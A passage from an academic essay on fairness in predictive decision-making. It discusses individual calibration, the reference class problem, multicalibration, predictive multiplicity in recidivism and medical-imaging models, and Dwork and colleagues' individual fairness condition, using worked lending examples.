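### When individual calibration is necessary

Individual calibration is sufficient for fair treatment in the descriptive sense. If r(x) = π(i) for every applicant, then s(r(x)) = s(π(i)) for any rule s that depends on π(i), so all applicants get the treatment the rule prescribes.

The converse holds only for some rules. Suppose everyone gets the prescribed treatment, so that s(r(x)) = s(π(i)). If s is strictly monotonic, different inputs always give different outputs, so the two sides can be equal only if r(x) = π(i). Fair treatment then requires individual calibration, as Bothmann and colleagues prove.

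A fee based on risk is a rule of this kind. Suppose the lender accepts everyone but charges an advance fee of 5,000(1 − π(i)) euros to cover its expected loss. A renter with π(i) = 0.9 should pay 500 euros, but her score of 0.75 makes the fee 1,250. A renter with π(i) = 0.6 also pays 1,250 when he should pay 2,000. All owners pay 1,000, although half of them should pay 500 and the other half 1,500. The lender therefore charges all 200 applicants the wrong amount, whereas the cutoff led to the wrong decision for 100 of them.

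Treatment based on a cutoff is not strictly monotonic in the score, so an error changes an applicant's treatment only if it moves their score across the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.80, a model could give a score of 1 to every applicant whose correct score is at least 0.80 and a score of 0 to everyone else. Almost all of these scores would be badly wrong, but every decision would still be right.

However, they would do so only at that cutoff, or for a rule that drew the same line. Whenever a person's score differs from π(i), some cutoff lies between the two, and a lender using that cutoff will treat the person wrongly. A good renter with a score of 0.75 loses out at every cutoff above 0.75 up to 0.90. Individual calibration is therefore more than any one cutoff requires, but it is exactly what is required if lenders with different cutoffs rely on the same score.

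### Equal treatment with wrong scores

A model can also make large errors and still treat people with the same probability equally. Suppose a model squares everyone's true probability. An applicant at 0.9 scores 0.81, one at 0.85 scores about 0.72 and one at 0.6 scores 0.36. Every score is wrong except for people at exactly 0 or 1, but people with the same probability still get the same score, and the order of applicants is unchanged.

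If the lender keeps its cutoff of 0.80 for the score, it will in effect require a repayment probability of about 0.894. It will refuse an applicant whose probability is 0.85, though it meant to accept people like her. But it will also refuse everyone else with a probability of 0.85 or lower. Its treatment, s(π(i)²), is still a monotonic function of π(i), so the lender has done nothing wrong if the only requirements are to treat equals equally and never put a worse risk ahead of a better one.

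So poor individual calibration doesn't by itself violate the rule about equals. Showing that this applicant was treated unfairly requires a fixed rule s, such as a cutoff at a true probability of 0.80, not just some monotonic rule. Her complaint is then that she got less than the rule prescribed, which is noncomparative in Feinberg's sense.

It isn't obvious why she would be entitled to that particular cutoff, which in this example comes from the lender's profits and losses. A stricter lender might refuse her without making any error. She might have a claim to a particular rule if a law fixed it or the lender announced it. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, consider whether people who rely on an employer's announced criteria gain a right to have the employer apply those criteria. They think such a right is possible but are unsure that reliance is usually enough to create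 it.

Aristotle's geometric proportion makes the rule stricter when the good can be divided. Suppose a fund divides 1,500 euros between two students in proportion to their chances of finishing a course, which are 0.9 and 0.6, so they should get 900 and 600 euros. If the model's scores were the squares of these chances, the students would get about 1,038 and 462 euros, and the second could complain that the ratio was wrong. If the model instead halved both chances, the division would still be correct, because even strict proportion requires only that the scores have the right ratio to each other.

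Distortions that keep people in the right order are a special case. Coarsening gives unequal people the same score, and in the renters and owners example it also put worse risks ahead of better ones. Bothmann and colleagues' argument is strong against both errors, because they violate every monotonic rule that distinguishes between the people concerned. For errors that only stretch or compress the scale, the argument also has to show that people were owed one particular rule.

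Some treatment should not depend on a prediction. In Aristotle's example, a judge must return what a cheat took from his victim, and even an accurate forecast of how either man will behave next year is irrelevant. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe housing authorities that give veterans priority over households with particularly heavy rents. Whether or not the policy is a good one, the authorities can apply it by checking service records, without predicting anything. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that people may consider a process good even if it isn't very accurate, because it considers need or desert or lets them contest the result.

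The formula t = s(w) still fits these cases, but w stands for something other than a probability. The authority must get w right, and a clerk who records a veteran as a civilian causes much the same trouble as the clerk who misfiled Jonas's payments. But both clerks are wrong about a present or past fact. On this argument, *predictive* accuracy is necessary only where a norm makes treatment depend on a prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) accept a similar limit in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They recommend treating similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates one can produce, but say this strategy is not universally applicable.

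### Is almost everyone treated unfairly?

No lender's records contain everything that bears on repayment, so no real model is individually calibrated. Bothmann and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, almost everyone is therefore treated unfairly. Even a score that is wrong by only 0.001 changes the fee by 5 euros, and under this definition a borrower who pays 505 euros when she should pay 500 has been treated unfairly.

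A standard that nearly every decision fails is not much use for telling good decisions from bad ones. Bothmann and colleagues reply that one can ignore deviations within a tolerance range. This works well for the fee. If the range is 50 euros either way, the borrower who pays 505 has no complaint, but the good renter who pays 1,250 clearly does.

Cutoffs are harder to handle. If the tolerance applies to scores and is set at 0.10, every owner's score is within the range, although half of the owners get loans that the rule would deny them. Every renter's score is outside the range, although the lender is right to refuse half of the renters. If the tolerance applies to the treatment instead, it has nothing to measure, because a person either gets the loan or doesn't.

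A wrong decision about an applicant close to the cutoff is a minor matter for the lender, but it can harm the applicant as much as a much larger error would. If the lender earns 1,000 euros on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a default, it breaks even when the probability of repayment is exactly 0.80. Refusing an applicant at 0.81 then costs the lender only 50 euros on average, while the applicant goes without the whole loan.

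How wide the range should be also depends on norms. An error of 0.05 may be acceptable when deciding who gets a shop's credit card but unacceptable when deciding whom to detain. The reply therefore avoids the absurd conclusion, but it adds another choice that somebody has to justify, alongside the choices of w and s. A simpler way to make "almost everyone" less troubling is to treat unfairness as a matter of degree. Almost everyone is late by a few seconds, but we can still distinguish that from being an hour late.

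### Unfairness or bad luck?

Suppose the lender acted in good faith and had only the housing data. The good renter didn't get the loan that the rule prescribed, but it is less clear that anyone treated her unfairly.

Aristotle only partly supports Bothmann and colleagues. He distinguishes suffering something unjust from being treated unjustly, which he says requires someone else to act unjustly. A distributor who judges in ignorance does not act unjustly as far as the law is concerned, though the judgement is still unjust in a sense. By his standards, the good renter has suffered an unjust result, but the lender may not have treated her unjustly.

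Aristotle also divides harm done in ignorance into misfortunes, which could not reasonably have been expected, and mistakes, which could have been expected but did not come from vice. Refusing a renter is a misfortune if her finances are sound only because of an inheritance that no lender could have found out about. But anyone who lends for a living knows that some renters are excellent risks, so the lender in the example could have expected a model with only one feature to turn many of them away. Those refusals are mistakes. An estimate from 20 borrowers is also a mistake, because a competent analyst knows how unreliable it is.

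Creel and Hellman are more sceptical of the renter's complaint. They argue that when an imperfect tool misclassifies a borrower who is a good risk, the decision is not arbitrary if the tool generally serves the lender's aims. They add that an isolated decision does not wrong a person even if it is arbitrary, unless some other right is at stake, as in criminal justice. On their view, a defendant whom a court detains because of an honest error has a complaint that a refused borrower lacks.

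Creel and Hellman see a moral problem when many decision-makers rely on the same tool. If five lenders' models each wrongly refuse one good borrower in ten, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given good borrower is one in 100,000. If all five lenders use the same model, the chance is one in ten. Creel and Hellman note that over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use the same automated screening system for job candidates. They argue that the wrong in such cases is that people lose access to a broad range of opportunities.

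This is a good account of why some errors matter more than others, but it doesn't show that the first refusal was fair. If one lender's mistake kept the good renter from buying a flat she wanted, a loan offer the following month might not make up for it. Both answers can be right, because Creel and Hellman ask whether the lender wronged her, while "descriptively unfair" means only that she didn't get what the rule prescribed.

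Another common approach, according to *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, takes fairness to require that procedures not be arbitrary. This approach would treat coarsening and estimation error differently. The lender has a reason for refusing renters under the coarse model, because they do repay less often than owners. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, considers it reasonable for employers and bank managers to use observable features that support such estimates. A decision based on a chance pattern in a small sample has no such support. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this error, known as overfitting, a form of arbitrariness, because the predictive power meant to justify the decision is an illusion. If fairness is only the absence of arbitrariness, the renter has a weaker complaint about coarsening than about estimation error, even when coarsening harms her more.

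In complaining about coarsening, the renter can reasonably ask the lender to look at her income, but she can't ask it to judge her as an individual without comparing her to other people. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, drawing on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, give the example of a skilled driver who pays a high insurance premium because he owns a red sports car. He can ask the insurer to take his driving skill into account. But even if it put a recording device in his car, it could interpret the data only by comparing him with other drivers who had similar recordings.

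The strength of that request depends on how much it would cost to grant. Schauer and others think that decision-makers may ignore relevant information if obtaining it costs more than it is worth. With a gain of 1,000 euros on a repaid loan and a loss of 4,000 on a default, each wrong decision in the example costs the lender an average of 500 euros. There are 100 wrong decisions among 200 applicants, so the lender could spend up to 250 euros per applicant on information that revealed who would repay, without ending up worse off. If checking a payslip would reveal this for 20 euros, the lender has little excuse for not checking.

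The lender's own costs and benefits are an unreliable guide to how finely it should distinguish between people, though. When it charges a fee instead of using a cutoff, each good renter pays 750 euros too much and each weaker one pays 750 too little. The lender still collects the correct total, so it has no financial reason to find out more unless a better-informed competitor attracts the good renters. But a good renter would gladly pay for the 20-euro check herself. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan ask why the decision-maker's calculation alone should settle the matter.

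They also point out that automation can exclude information that is easy to collect, such as a fact that a person may be willing to volunteer but the software has no field for. In one automated system for deciding who should get a state-funded caregiver, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because that person was an amputee. A human decision-maker who heard the reason would have understood at once.

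If the question is whether to blame the lender, Corbett-Davies and Goel's standard, the most accurate estimates one can produce, fits these cases better than π(i) does. A lender that has made every reasonable effort can still refuse a good renter, and it would be harsh to call the lender unfair for that, even though its own rule prescribes a different result for her. Bothmann and colleagues show that bad prediction produces such results even where no attribute is protected. To accuse the lender of unfairness, the renter must also show that it could have predicted better with effort it ought to have made.

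## Does each person have a true probability?

The good renter's complaint assumed that her own probability of repaying was 0.9, rather than the 0.75 that the lender gave to all renters. Nobody can observe that probability, because she will take out this loan only once and either repay it or default. If people have no true individual probability, π(i), then individual calibration requires scores to match something that doesn't exist.

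### One person, many groups

A bank can count defaults in a group and use the rate among similar people as one person's probability of default, but each person resembles different people in different ways. In the 1888 edition of *The Logic of Chance*, the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption. Both rates are correct, but the first gives John Smith, who is English and has consumption, a reason to stay at home, and the second gives him a reason to go.

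Philosophers call this the reference class problem, a name from Hans Reichenbach. He advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist, but often there is no single such group. A bank might have good data on renters and on self-employed people, but only four past borrowers who were both.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams and 40% of students fail statistics. Either figure could be taken as his risk of failing, but the first ignores the exam's difficulty and the second ignores Karl's ability. A good estimate would use both facts, but Dawid finds it far from obvious how to combine them. Adding more facts about Karl shrinks the group of similar students until it contains only Karl, who hasn't taken the exam yet, so the group has no results from which to estimate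 his risk.

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of all the main theories of probability face this problem, whether they treat probability as a frequency, a degree of belief or a physical tendency. He proposed that probability is always conditional on something. On this view, a borrower has one probability of default given that she rents and another given that she rents and is self-employed, but she has no unconditional probability for the bank to discover. Hájek conceded that this doesn't tell the bank which condition to use.

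### If the outcome is already settled

If someone who knew every relevant fact could predict with certainty who will default, then π(i) is always 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives 100 borrowers a default score of 0.2, and 20 of them default. The score was 0.8 too low for those 20 and 0.2 too high for the other 80. The model is perfectly calibrated for this group, yet all its scores are wrong, as any score strictly between 0 and 1 would be.

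Individual calibration would then require perfect foresight. It would also distort the treatment rule. The lender's risk-based fee of 5,000(1 − π(i)) euros, where π(i) is the probability that person i repays, would be zero for people who will repay and 5,000 euros for people who will default. Cutoffs would stop mattering too, because a lender that requires a probability of 0.80 and one that requires 0.99 would lend to exactly the same people. Lenders use fees and cutoffs because they don't know who will repay, so it makes little sense to apply them to probabilities that are all 0 or 1.

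Dawid discusses the same problem for a coin toss. With enough information about the thumb, the coin and the air, the probability of heads would become 0 or 1, quantum effects aside. He has some sympathy for the reply that nobody who talks about risk has such detailed information in mind. Perhaps a person's probability settles at some value between 0 and 1 as one adds ordinary facts, well before reaching the level of molecules. But he sees little evidence that it does, and such evidence would be hard to collect, because with each added fact fewer people share all the same facts. He says in a footnote that there are no objective individual risks.

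He instead treats a risk as relative to a stated body of information. A score of 0.2 can then be right given the bank's records even if the future is fixed, because those records leave out the facts that fix it. A forecaster with more information would give these borrowers different scores that average 0.2. Similarly, payslips might divide the renters at 0.75 into some at 0.9 and some at 0.6, and further facts could divide each group again.

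Much of Bothmann and colleagues' argument still holds on this reading. Jonas's case doesn't depend on a true probability, because people with his real record default as often as people with Marta's, and the bank used a record that was partly someone else's. The good renter's 0.9 becomes the repayment rate among renters with payslips like hers. She can still complain that the lender should have looked at her payslip, but she can't claim that 0.9 is her real probability, since the estimate might be 0.7 given an even fuller file.

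The argument loses its fixed standard for whether each person was treated fairly, because somebody has to decide which information counts. Dawid suggests that a law could list the characteristics that courts should consider. He would accept a fairly short list, because forecasts based on very detailed information are harder to check.

### Testing scores without knowing the truth

*What Is Fairness?* accepts that nobody can check individual calibration one person at a time. It recommends checking calibration in every subgroup that a computer can identify.

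Dawid uses the weather to show how a subgroup can reveal a bad forecast. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. Her forecasts are calibrated overall, since half of the days are wet. But it rained on every odd-numbered day, so her forecasts fail the calibration test on those days. We can see this without knowing the true probability of rain on any day.

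Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Multicalibration* (2018). Analysts choose a large family of subgroups, which may overlap, such as renters, people under 30, and renters under 30. Within each subgroup, they compare each score with the share of people with that score who had the outcome. If they find a large enough mismatch, they shift those people's scores to remove it and search again. They stop when no subgroup has a large mismatch.

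The bank's 100 applicants from the eastern and western districts provide a small example. The scores are probabilities of default.

| Group | People | Share who defaulted | Corrected score | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, score 0.2 | 30 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| West, score 0.2 | 30 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| East, score 0.6 | 20 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| West, score 0.6 | 20 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.002 |

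The last column gives the mean squared error, or Brier score, which is the average of (score − outcome)² over all applicants, where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that if a group makes up a share μ of the population and its scores are off by Δ on average, correcting them by Δ reduces the error by exactly μΔ². For eastern applicants with a score of 0.2, the reduction is 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003. The four corrections together reduce the error from 0.192 to 0.182.

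The same formula shows why the search must end. Suppose the analysts correct only groups that contain at least 5% of applicants and have scores that are off by at least 0.05. Each correction then reduces the error by at least 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125. The error starts at 0.192 and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 1,536 corrections. Correcting the scores of renters may make those of people under 30 inaccurate again, and the analysts then have to correct them again. But the total error falls every time, so the analysts never return to an earlier set of scores.

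A real bank would need far more than 100 people. If the long-run default rate among eastern applicants with a score of 0.2 were 20%, a sample of 30 would contain three or fewer defaults about 12% of the time, and correcting the scores to match such a sample would make them worse. According to Roth and colleagues, the amount of data needed grows only modestly with the number of subgroups. Finding a faulty subgroup can be harder, because a family may contain millions of subgroups and the analysts need an efficient way to search them.

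Multicalibration also can't find groups that the records don't describe. If the lender records only housing, no search will separate the good renters from the others. Roth and colleagues note that if each person counted as a subgroup, only the true individual probabilities would pass, but no one could collect the data for that test. With any set of subgroups that people can test, two models may both pass yet disagree widely about many individuals. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, adds that any imperfect model will remain miscalibrated for some group.

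### Simulated outcomes and random forecasts

In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues instead ask whether anyone could tell a model's predicted outcomes from real ones. For each applicant, a computer draws a simulated outcome using the model's score, so a person who scores 0.2 "defaults" with a 20% chance. An examiner, in practice another program, receives applicants with either their real outcomes or the simulated ones. The model passes if no examiner in a chosen class can reliably tell the difference.

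The bank's uncorrected model would fail easily, because an examiner could count the defaults in the eastern district, where the real rate is 26% and the simulated rate would be about 36%.

The test is harder to pass when the examiners can see more. If they see only people and outcomes, they can test whether the average score is right in each subgroup. If they also see the scores, the test amounts to multicalibration. In stricter versions, they can also ask for the model's scores for other people or read its code.

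Even a model that passes may not give anyone's true probability. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked the wet days at random before the start of time, so each day's probability is 0 or 1. We couldn't tell from any weather record which world we live in. A forecast of 50% for every day would pass in both, unless an examiner had God's list of wet days. Passing therefore means that examiners of a certain kind can't find an error, which is useful to know about a score but weaker than the score being equal to π(i).

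*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* by Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) uses "individual calibration" in a different sense, for forecasts of quantities such as the number of months Marta will take to repay. Each forecast gives a probability for each part of a range of possible values. The model draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and is trained to give a forecast in which the probability of a value below the true one is r. If Marta takes 24 months, the ideal forecast gives a 90% chance of less than 24 months when r is 0.9, and a 10% chance when r is 0.1.

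Over many random draws, the forecast for Marta would be too low about as often as too high. Calibration can hold for her alone, even though she repays only once, because it is assessed over the model's draws. Bothmann and colleagues require the forecast she actually receives to be right, which this method does not ensure. The method prevents errors that consistently count against one person, but the bank will probably use only one draw for each person, so two people with the same record can receive different forecasts.

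### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chance also affects ordinary models, though less visibly. If analysts had drawn a slightly different sample of past borrowers or chosen other reasonable settings, they would have built a different model. It might be just as accurate overall but give some people different predictions. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured how many people get different predictions from rules of similar accuracy. They used eight American datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court. For each dataset, they found the most accurate rule that adds up points for a defendant's features. They then counted the people who would get a different prediction from at least one other such rule with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. The share ranged from 4% to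 53% of people, depending on the dataset.

In ProPublica's COMPAS data on 5,380 defendants, the predictions for 44% depended on which of the similarly accurate rules was used. Switching from the best rule to the competitor that differed from it most would change the predictions for 17%. Marx and colleagues show two rules, each with an error rate of 32.7%, that disagree about whether one defendant will be arrested again.

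The 44% figure includes everyone about whom even one competing rule disagrees. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how evenly models are split. They drew 101 random samples from part of the COMPAS data, trained a model on each, and compared the models' predictions for defendants they had set aside. For about half of these defendants, two models picked at random agreed less than 70% of the time, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly, so the prediction depended on little more than which random sample the model was trained on.

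Counting conflicting yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate how much models disagree, because nearly equal scores, such as 0.49 and 0.51, can fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 cutoff. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) compares the scores themselves. In rearrest data, it found that switching to one competing model that performs nearly as well could move the scores of up to 5.4% of people by at least 20 percentage points. That is far fewer than the 17% whose yes-or-no prediction could change, but a shift of that size could easily decide whether a court detains someone.

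Competing rules can also disagree more often about some groups than others. When Marx and colleagues studied predictions of violent crime, the rules disagreed about 72.9% of African American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. For rearrest, the 2022 comparison of scores found ambiguous scores for 39% of African American, 49% of white and 98% of Hispanic defendants. Which group is most affected seems to depend on the outcome and on how one measures disagreement.

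More recent work suggests that better models disagree less. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to classify medical images. Within each set of 50, the models differed only in the random numbers used to start training the network's last layer. With two exceptions in the main experiments, statistical tests detected no difference in accuracy within a set. Yet the share of images on which at least one model disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models.

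For the ultrasound images, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. For X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and agreement hardly changed. This somewhat supports the view that good prediction helps fairness, since chance decides fewer cases when models are more accurate. But Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every model in a set got wrong, so agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is correct.

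*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found less disagreement than the COMPAS studies did. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where a tool called RisCanvi has informed decisions about prisoners since 2009. They built 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and tested them on people released in 2019. Two rules picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the cutoff.

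One reason may be that Singh and Castillo accepted only rules that had small gaps in error rates between groups and never raised a person's score for signs of rehabilitation. Another may be that they compared a limited number of rules. When Marx and colleagues replaced their exhaustive search of the COMPAS data with a pool of 1,100 models from standard software, the share of people with conflicting predictions fell from 44% to 10%. The Catalan figure of about 30% could therefore be too low.

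### When does an arbitrary prediction wrong someone?

Suppose a bank picks one of two equally accurate models, and it refuses a borrower who would have got a loan under the other. The bank applied the same model to everyone, so it didn't refuse her on a whim, but it had no reason to choose that model over the other.

By Creel and Hellman's standard, she has no serious complaint if other lenders are open to her, and predictive multiplicity can even help borrowers by making lenders less likely to make the same errors. Where many decision-makers share a model, Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness so that the same people don't lose out everywhere.

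A prisoner can't go to another prison service for a second opinion, and his liberty is at stake. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 rules produces, in line with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. They compared this policy with the single scoring rules they had started their search with. The share of non-reoffenders the tool wrongly classed as future reoffenders fell from 43% to 28%, while the share of reoffenders it missed rose from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy increased from about 65% to 71% because most people in the test did not reoffend.

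The policy is attractive when a mistake means keeping someone in prison, although the extra missed cases harm the public. It wouldn't work for a fund with only ten scholarships to award, because giving every applicant their most favourable score wouldn't increase the number of scholarships, and the fund could end up choosing the applicants its models disagreed about most.

### Reconciling two models

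Roth and colleagues argue that analysts don't have to accept large disagreements between models, because they can use those disagreements to improve at least one of the models.

Suppose a bank has two models that predict default, and for a certain set of people the first gives a score of 0.3 and the second gives 0.7. The bank collects new data on people of this kind and finds that half of them default. The first model's squared error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 for each person who defaults and 0.3² = 0.09 for each person who repays, for an average of 0.29. Changing its score to 0.5 makes the squared error 0.25 for everyone, a reduction of 0.04. The second model is wrong by the same amount in the other direction, so changing its score to 0.5 also reduces its error by 0.04. If the set contains a tenth of all applicants, each model's average error over the whole population falls by 0.004.

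The outcome rate doesn't have to be halfway between the scores. If 30% of these people defaulted, the first model would be right on average. The second would be off by 0.4, and correcting it would reduce its error on the set by 0.16. Whatever the rate is, at least one of two scores that are 0.4 apart must be off by at least 0.2.

In general, the analysts find everyone for whom the models' scores differ by more than a chosen margin. They split these people into two groups by which model gives the higher score, then compare each model's average score in each group with that group's outcome rate. They correct the model with the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups, and repeat the process. As with multicalibration, every correction reduces the squared error by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end. When it does, the models differ by more than the margin for only a small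 share of people.

This is a strong argument against the claim that the data can't help us choose between two equally accurate models that often disagree widely. Roth and colleagues say multiplicity appears in studies partly because analysts restrict themselves to one type of model, such as a simple points system. A corrected model may no longer be of that type, so a court that wants a rule short enough to print on a card may have to accept more disagreement between models.

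The guarantee also requires a lot of data. To bring two models within 0.1 of each other for about 90% of people, the formula calls for on the order of 800,000 new records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Roth and colleagues call their data requirement remarkably small because it stays the same however complicated the models are. Fewer records may be enough in practice, but the COMPAS dataset that Marx and colleagues used had only 5,380 people.

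Even with unlimited data, reconciliation doesn't settle what any one person's probability is. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees agreement, not truth. Suppose that, with fuller records, half of the people in the example would fall into a group with a default rate of 0.3 and the other half into a group with a rate of 0.7. The first model was exactly right about half of them before the correction, but afterwards both models predict 0.5 and are wrong by 0.2 about everyone.

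The correction can also change who gets a loan. Marta's bank lends to people whose score for default is below one third. With the first model, it would have lent to everyone in the set, including the half for whom 0.3 was the right score, but with the corrected model it refuses them all. The bank avoids many bad loans, and its scores are better on average, but the safer half now have the same complaint as the good renter. Nobody can tell which of these people the bank should have accepted until it records a fact that separates the two halves. Another round of corrections could then give each half the right score.

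The models will also still disagree about a small group of people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who takes little comfort from hearing that the models agree about 99% of other people. They reply that such cases are rare enough for an institution to have experts review them or to use the more favourable score. That gives Kasey a fairer procedure, but the experts don't know his true probability either.

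## Is treating similar people similarly the same as predicting accurately?

Anyone with access to the bank's files can compare how it treated Jonas and Marta, even though nobody can compare Jonas's score with his true probability of repaying. Individual fairness applies this kind of comparison to everyone, requiring that people who are similar for the task be treated similarly.

The idea of treating similar people similarly is older than machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to Robert Guion, who studied employment tests. In 1966 he wrote that unfair discrimination occurs when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of being hired. He also saw that an employer can observe who succeeds but needs a model to estimate anyone's probability of success. Guion's definition covers only people whose chances are exactly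 equal. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) extended the idea to people who are similar but not identical.

### A limit on differences in treatment

Dwork and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a metric, d(x, y), which gives the distance between any two people for the task in question. It runs from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are entirely different. A rule M then gives each person a probability of each possible treatment, and a random draw settles which one they get. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

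D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

D, the distance between two people's treatments, is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities of each treatment. If a bank can only lend or refuse, D is the difference between two applicants' chances of a loan. When the applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance, the other must have a chance of between 50% and 70%. Mathematicians call this limit a Lipschitz condition.

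The random draw is needed because, without it, two people's treatments are either identical or completely different, so D is 0 or 1. Any two people less than 1 apart would then have to get the same treatment.

Many rules satisfy the condition, and Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose the most useful one. The decision-maker assigns a loss to each possible treatment of each person, and a computer finds the treatment probabilities that minimise the expected loss while satisfying the condition for every pair of people. Both the expected loss and the condition are linear in those probabilities, so standard linear programming can solve the problem efficiently.

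In the example of the renters and owners, suppose the lender knows each of the 200 applicants' probability of repaying, and the metric is the difference between two applicants' probabilities. As before, the lender earns 1,000 euros on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a default.

| Probability of repaying | People | Average profit per loan | Chance of a loan with a cutoff of 0.80 | Chance under the best individually fair rule |
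|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 500 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 50 | −500 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 50 | −1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Expected total profit | | | 50,000 | 12,500 |

If the lender gave everyone at 0.9 a loan, the condition would force it to give people at 0.7 an 80% chance of a loan and people at 0.6 a 70% chance, and the lender would lose 5,000 euros overall. Under this condition, it does best financially by turning away most of the good borrowers.

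This odd result comes from the scale of the metric. Dwork and colleagues intend very dissimilar people to be close to 1 apart, but here the best and worst applicants are only 0.3 apart. If a regulator decided that a gap of 0.2 in the probability of repaying makes two people entirely different, it would multiply the distances by five, capping them at 1. The lender could then lend to everyone with a 0.9 probability of repaying and nobody else. Whoever supplies the metric therefore decides which differences matter and how much.

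### Fair without accuracy, and accurate without fairness

A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies the condition under any metric, because the distance between identical scores is zero. But its scores don't distinguish applicants who would repay from those who wouldn't, and they are also wrong on average, since 77.5% of these applicants would repay.

The condition limits how differently a lender may treat similar people but never requires the lender to treat different people differently, so it captures only half of Aristotle's rule. The model that scored renters at 0.75 and owners at 0.80 breaks the condition, because a renter and an owner who both have a probability of 0.9 get different scores. The lender could fix this by scoring all 200 applicants at 0.775, but the scores would be slightly less accurate. With a cutoff of 0.80, the good owners would lose their loans and the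 good renters would still be refused.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee individual fairness either. Suppose every score equals the person's true probability and the lender keeps its cutoff of 0.80. An applicant at 0.81 gets a loan and one at 0.79 doesn't. The cutoff, rather than the scores, breaks the fairness condition, because the applicants' treatments are 1 apart while the applicants are only 0.02 apart, or 0.1 on the regulator's stretched scale. Guion would not object, since people with equal probabilities still get equal treatment.

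To satisfy it on the stretched scale, the lender could let the chance of a loan rise steadily from zero at 0.70 to 100% at 0.90. The two applicants would have chances of 55% and 45%. But if the lender made a separate random draw for each, about 20% of the time the worse risk would get a loan and the better risk would not, which Bothmann and colleagues' treatment rule forbids. A lender that uses cutoffs must choose between never favoring a worse risk over a better one and never treating nearly equal applicants very differently.

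In one important case, accurate scores are also individually fair. If the metric is the difference between true probabilities, |π(i) − π(j)|, and the scores are individually calibrated, the distance between two people's scores equals the distance between the people, so the scores satisfy the condition. A fee that rises in proportion to risk also satisfies it, if we measure differences in the fee as shares of the maximum fee.

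Under this metric, individual calibration is enough to make scores individually fair, but it isn't necessary. If a model halved everyone's probability, people with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would score 0.45 and 0.30. Both scores are badly wrong, but they satisfy the condition because they differ by only 0.15, while the probabilities differ by 0.30.

This metric is also as hard to know as the probabilities. An agreed metric based on recorded facts is easier to use. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should be provable from finite evidence. With an agreed metric, two applicants' files and the chances the lender gave each of them are enough to prove a violation, whereas no amount of data can prove that one person's score differs from π(i).

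### Who decides who is similar?

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that the condition can't define fairness. He imagines software that recommends rejecting every applicant to a college. He also imagines a risk tool that satisfies the condition, whose makers then raise every defendant's score by the same large amount, which leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Similar people still get similar results in both cases, but the capable applicants and the defendants can rightly complain.

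One could reply that these systems are unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher answers that nobody would correct a rejected applicant who called the policy unfair, and that on many accounts fairness requires treatment no one could reasonably reject. Anyone who thinks fairness is always comparative will be less convinced.

Accuracy would solve only one of these problems. Individual calibration rules out the inflated risk scores, but a college could predict every applicant's success perfectly and still admit nobody. *What Is Fairness?* has the same gap, because treating everyone the same counts as a monotonic function of worthiness. Condemning the college requires a norm about whom it ought to admit.

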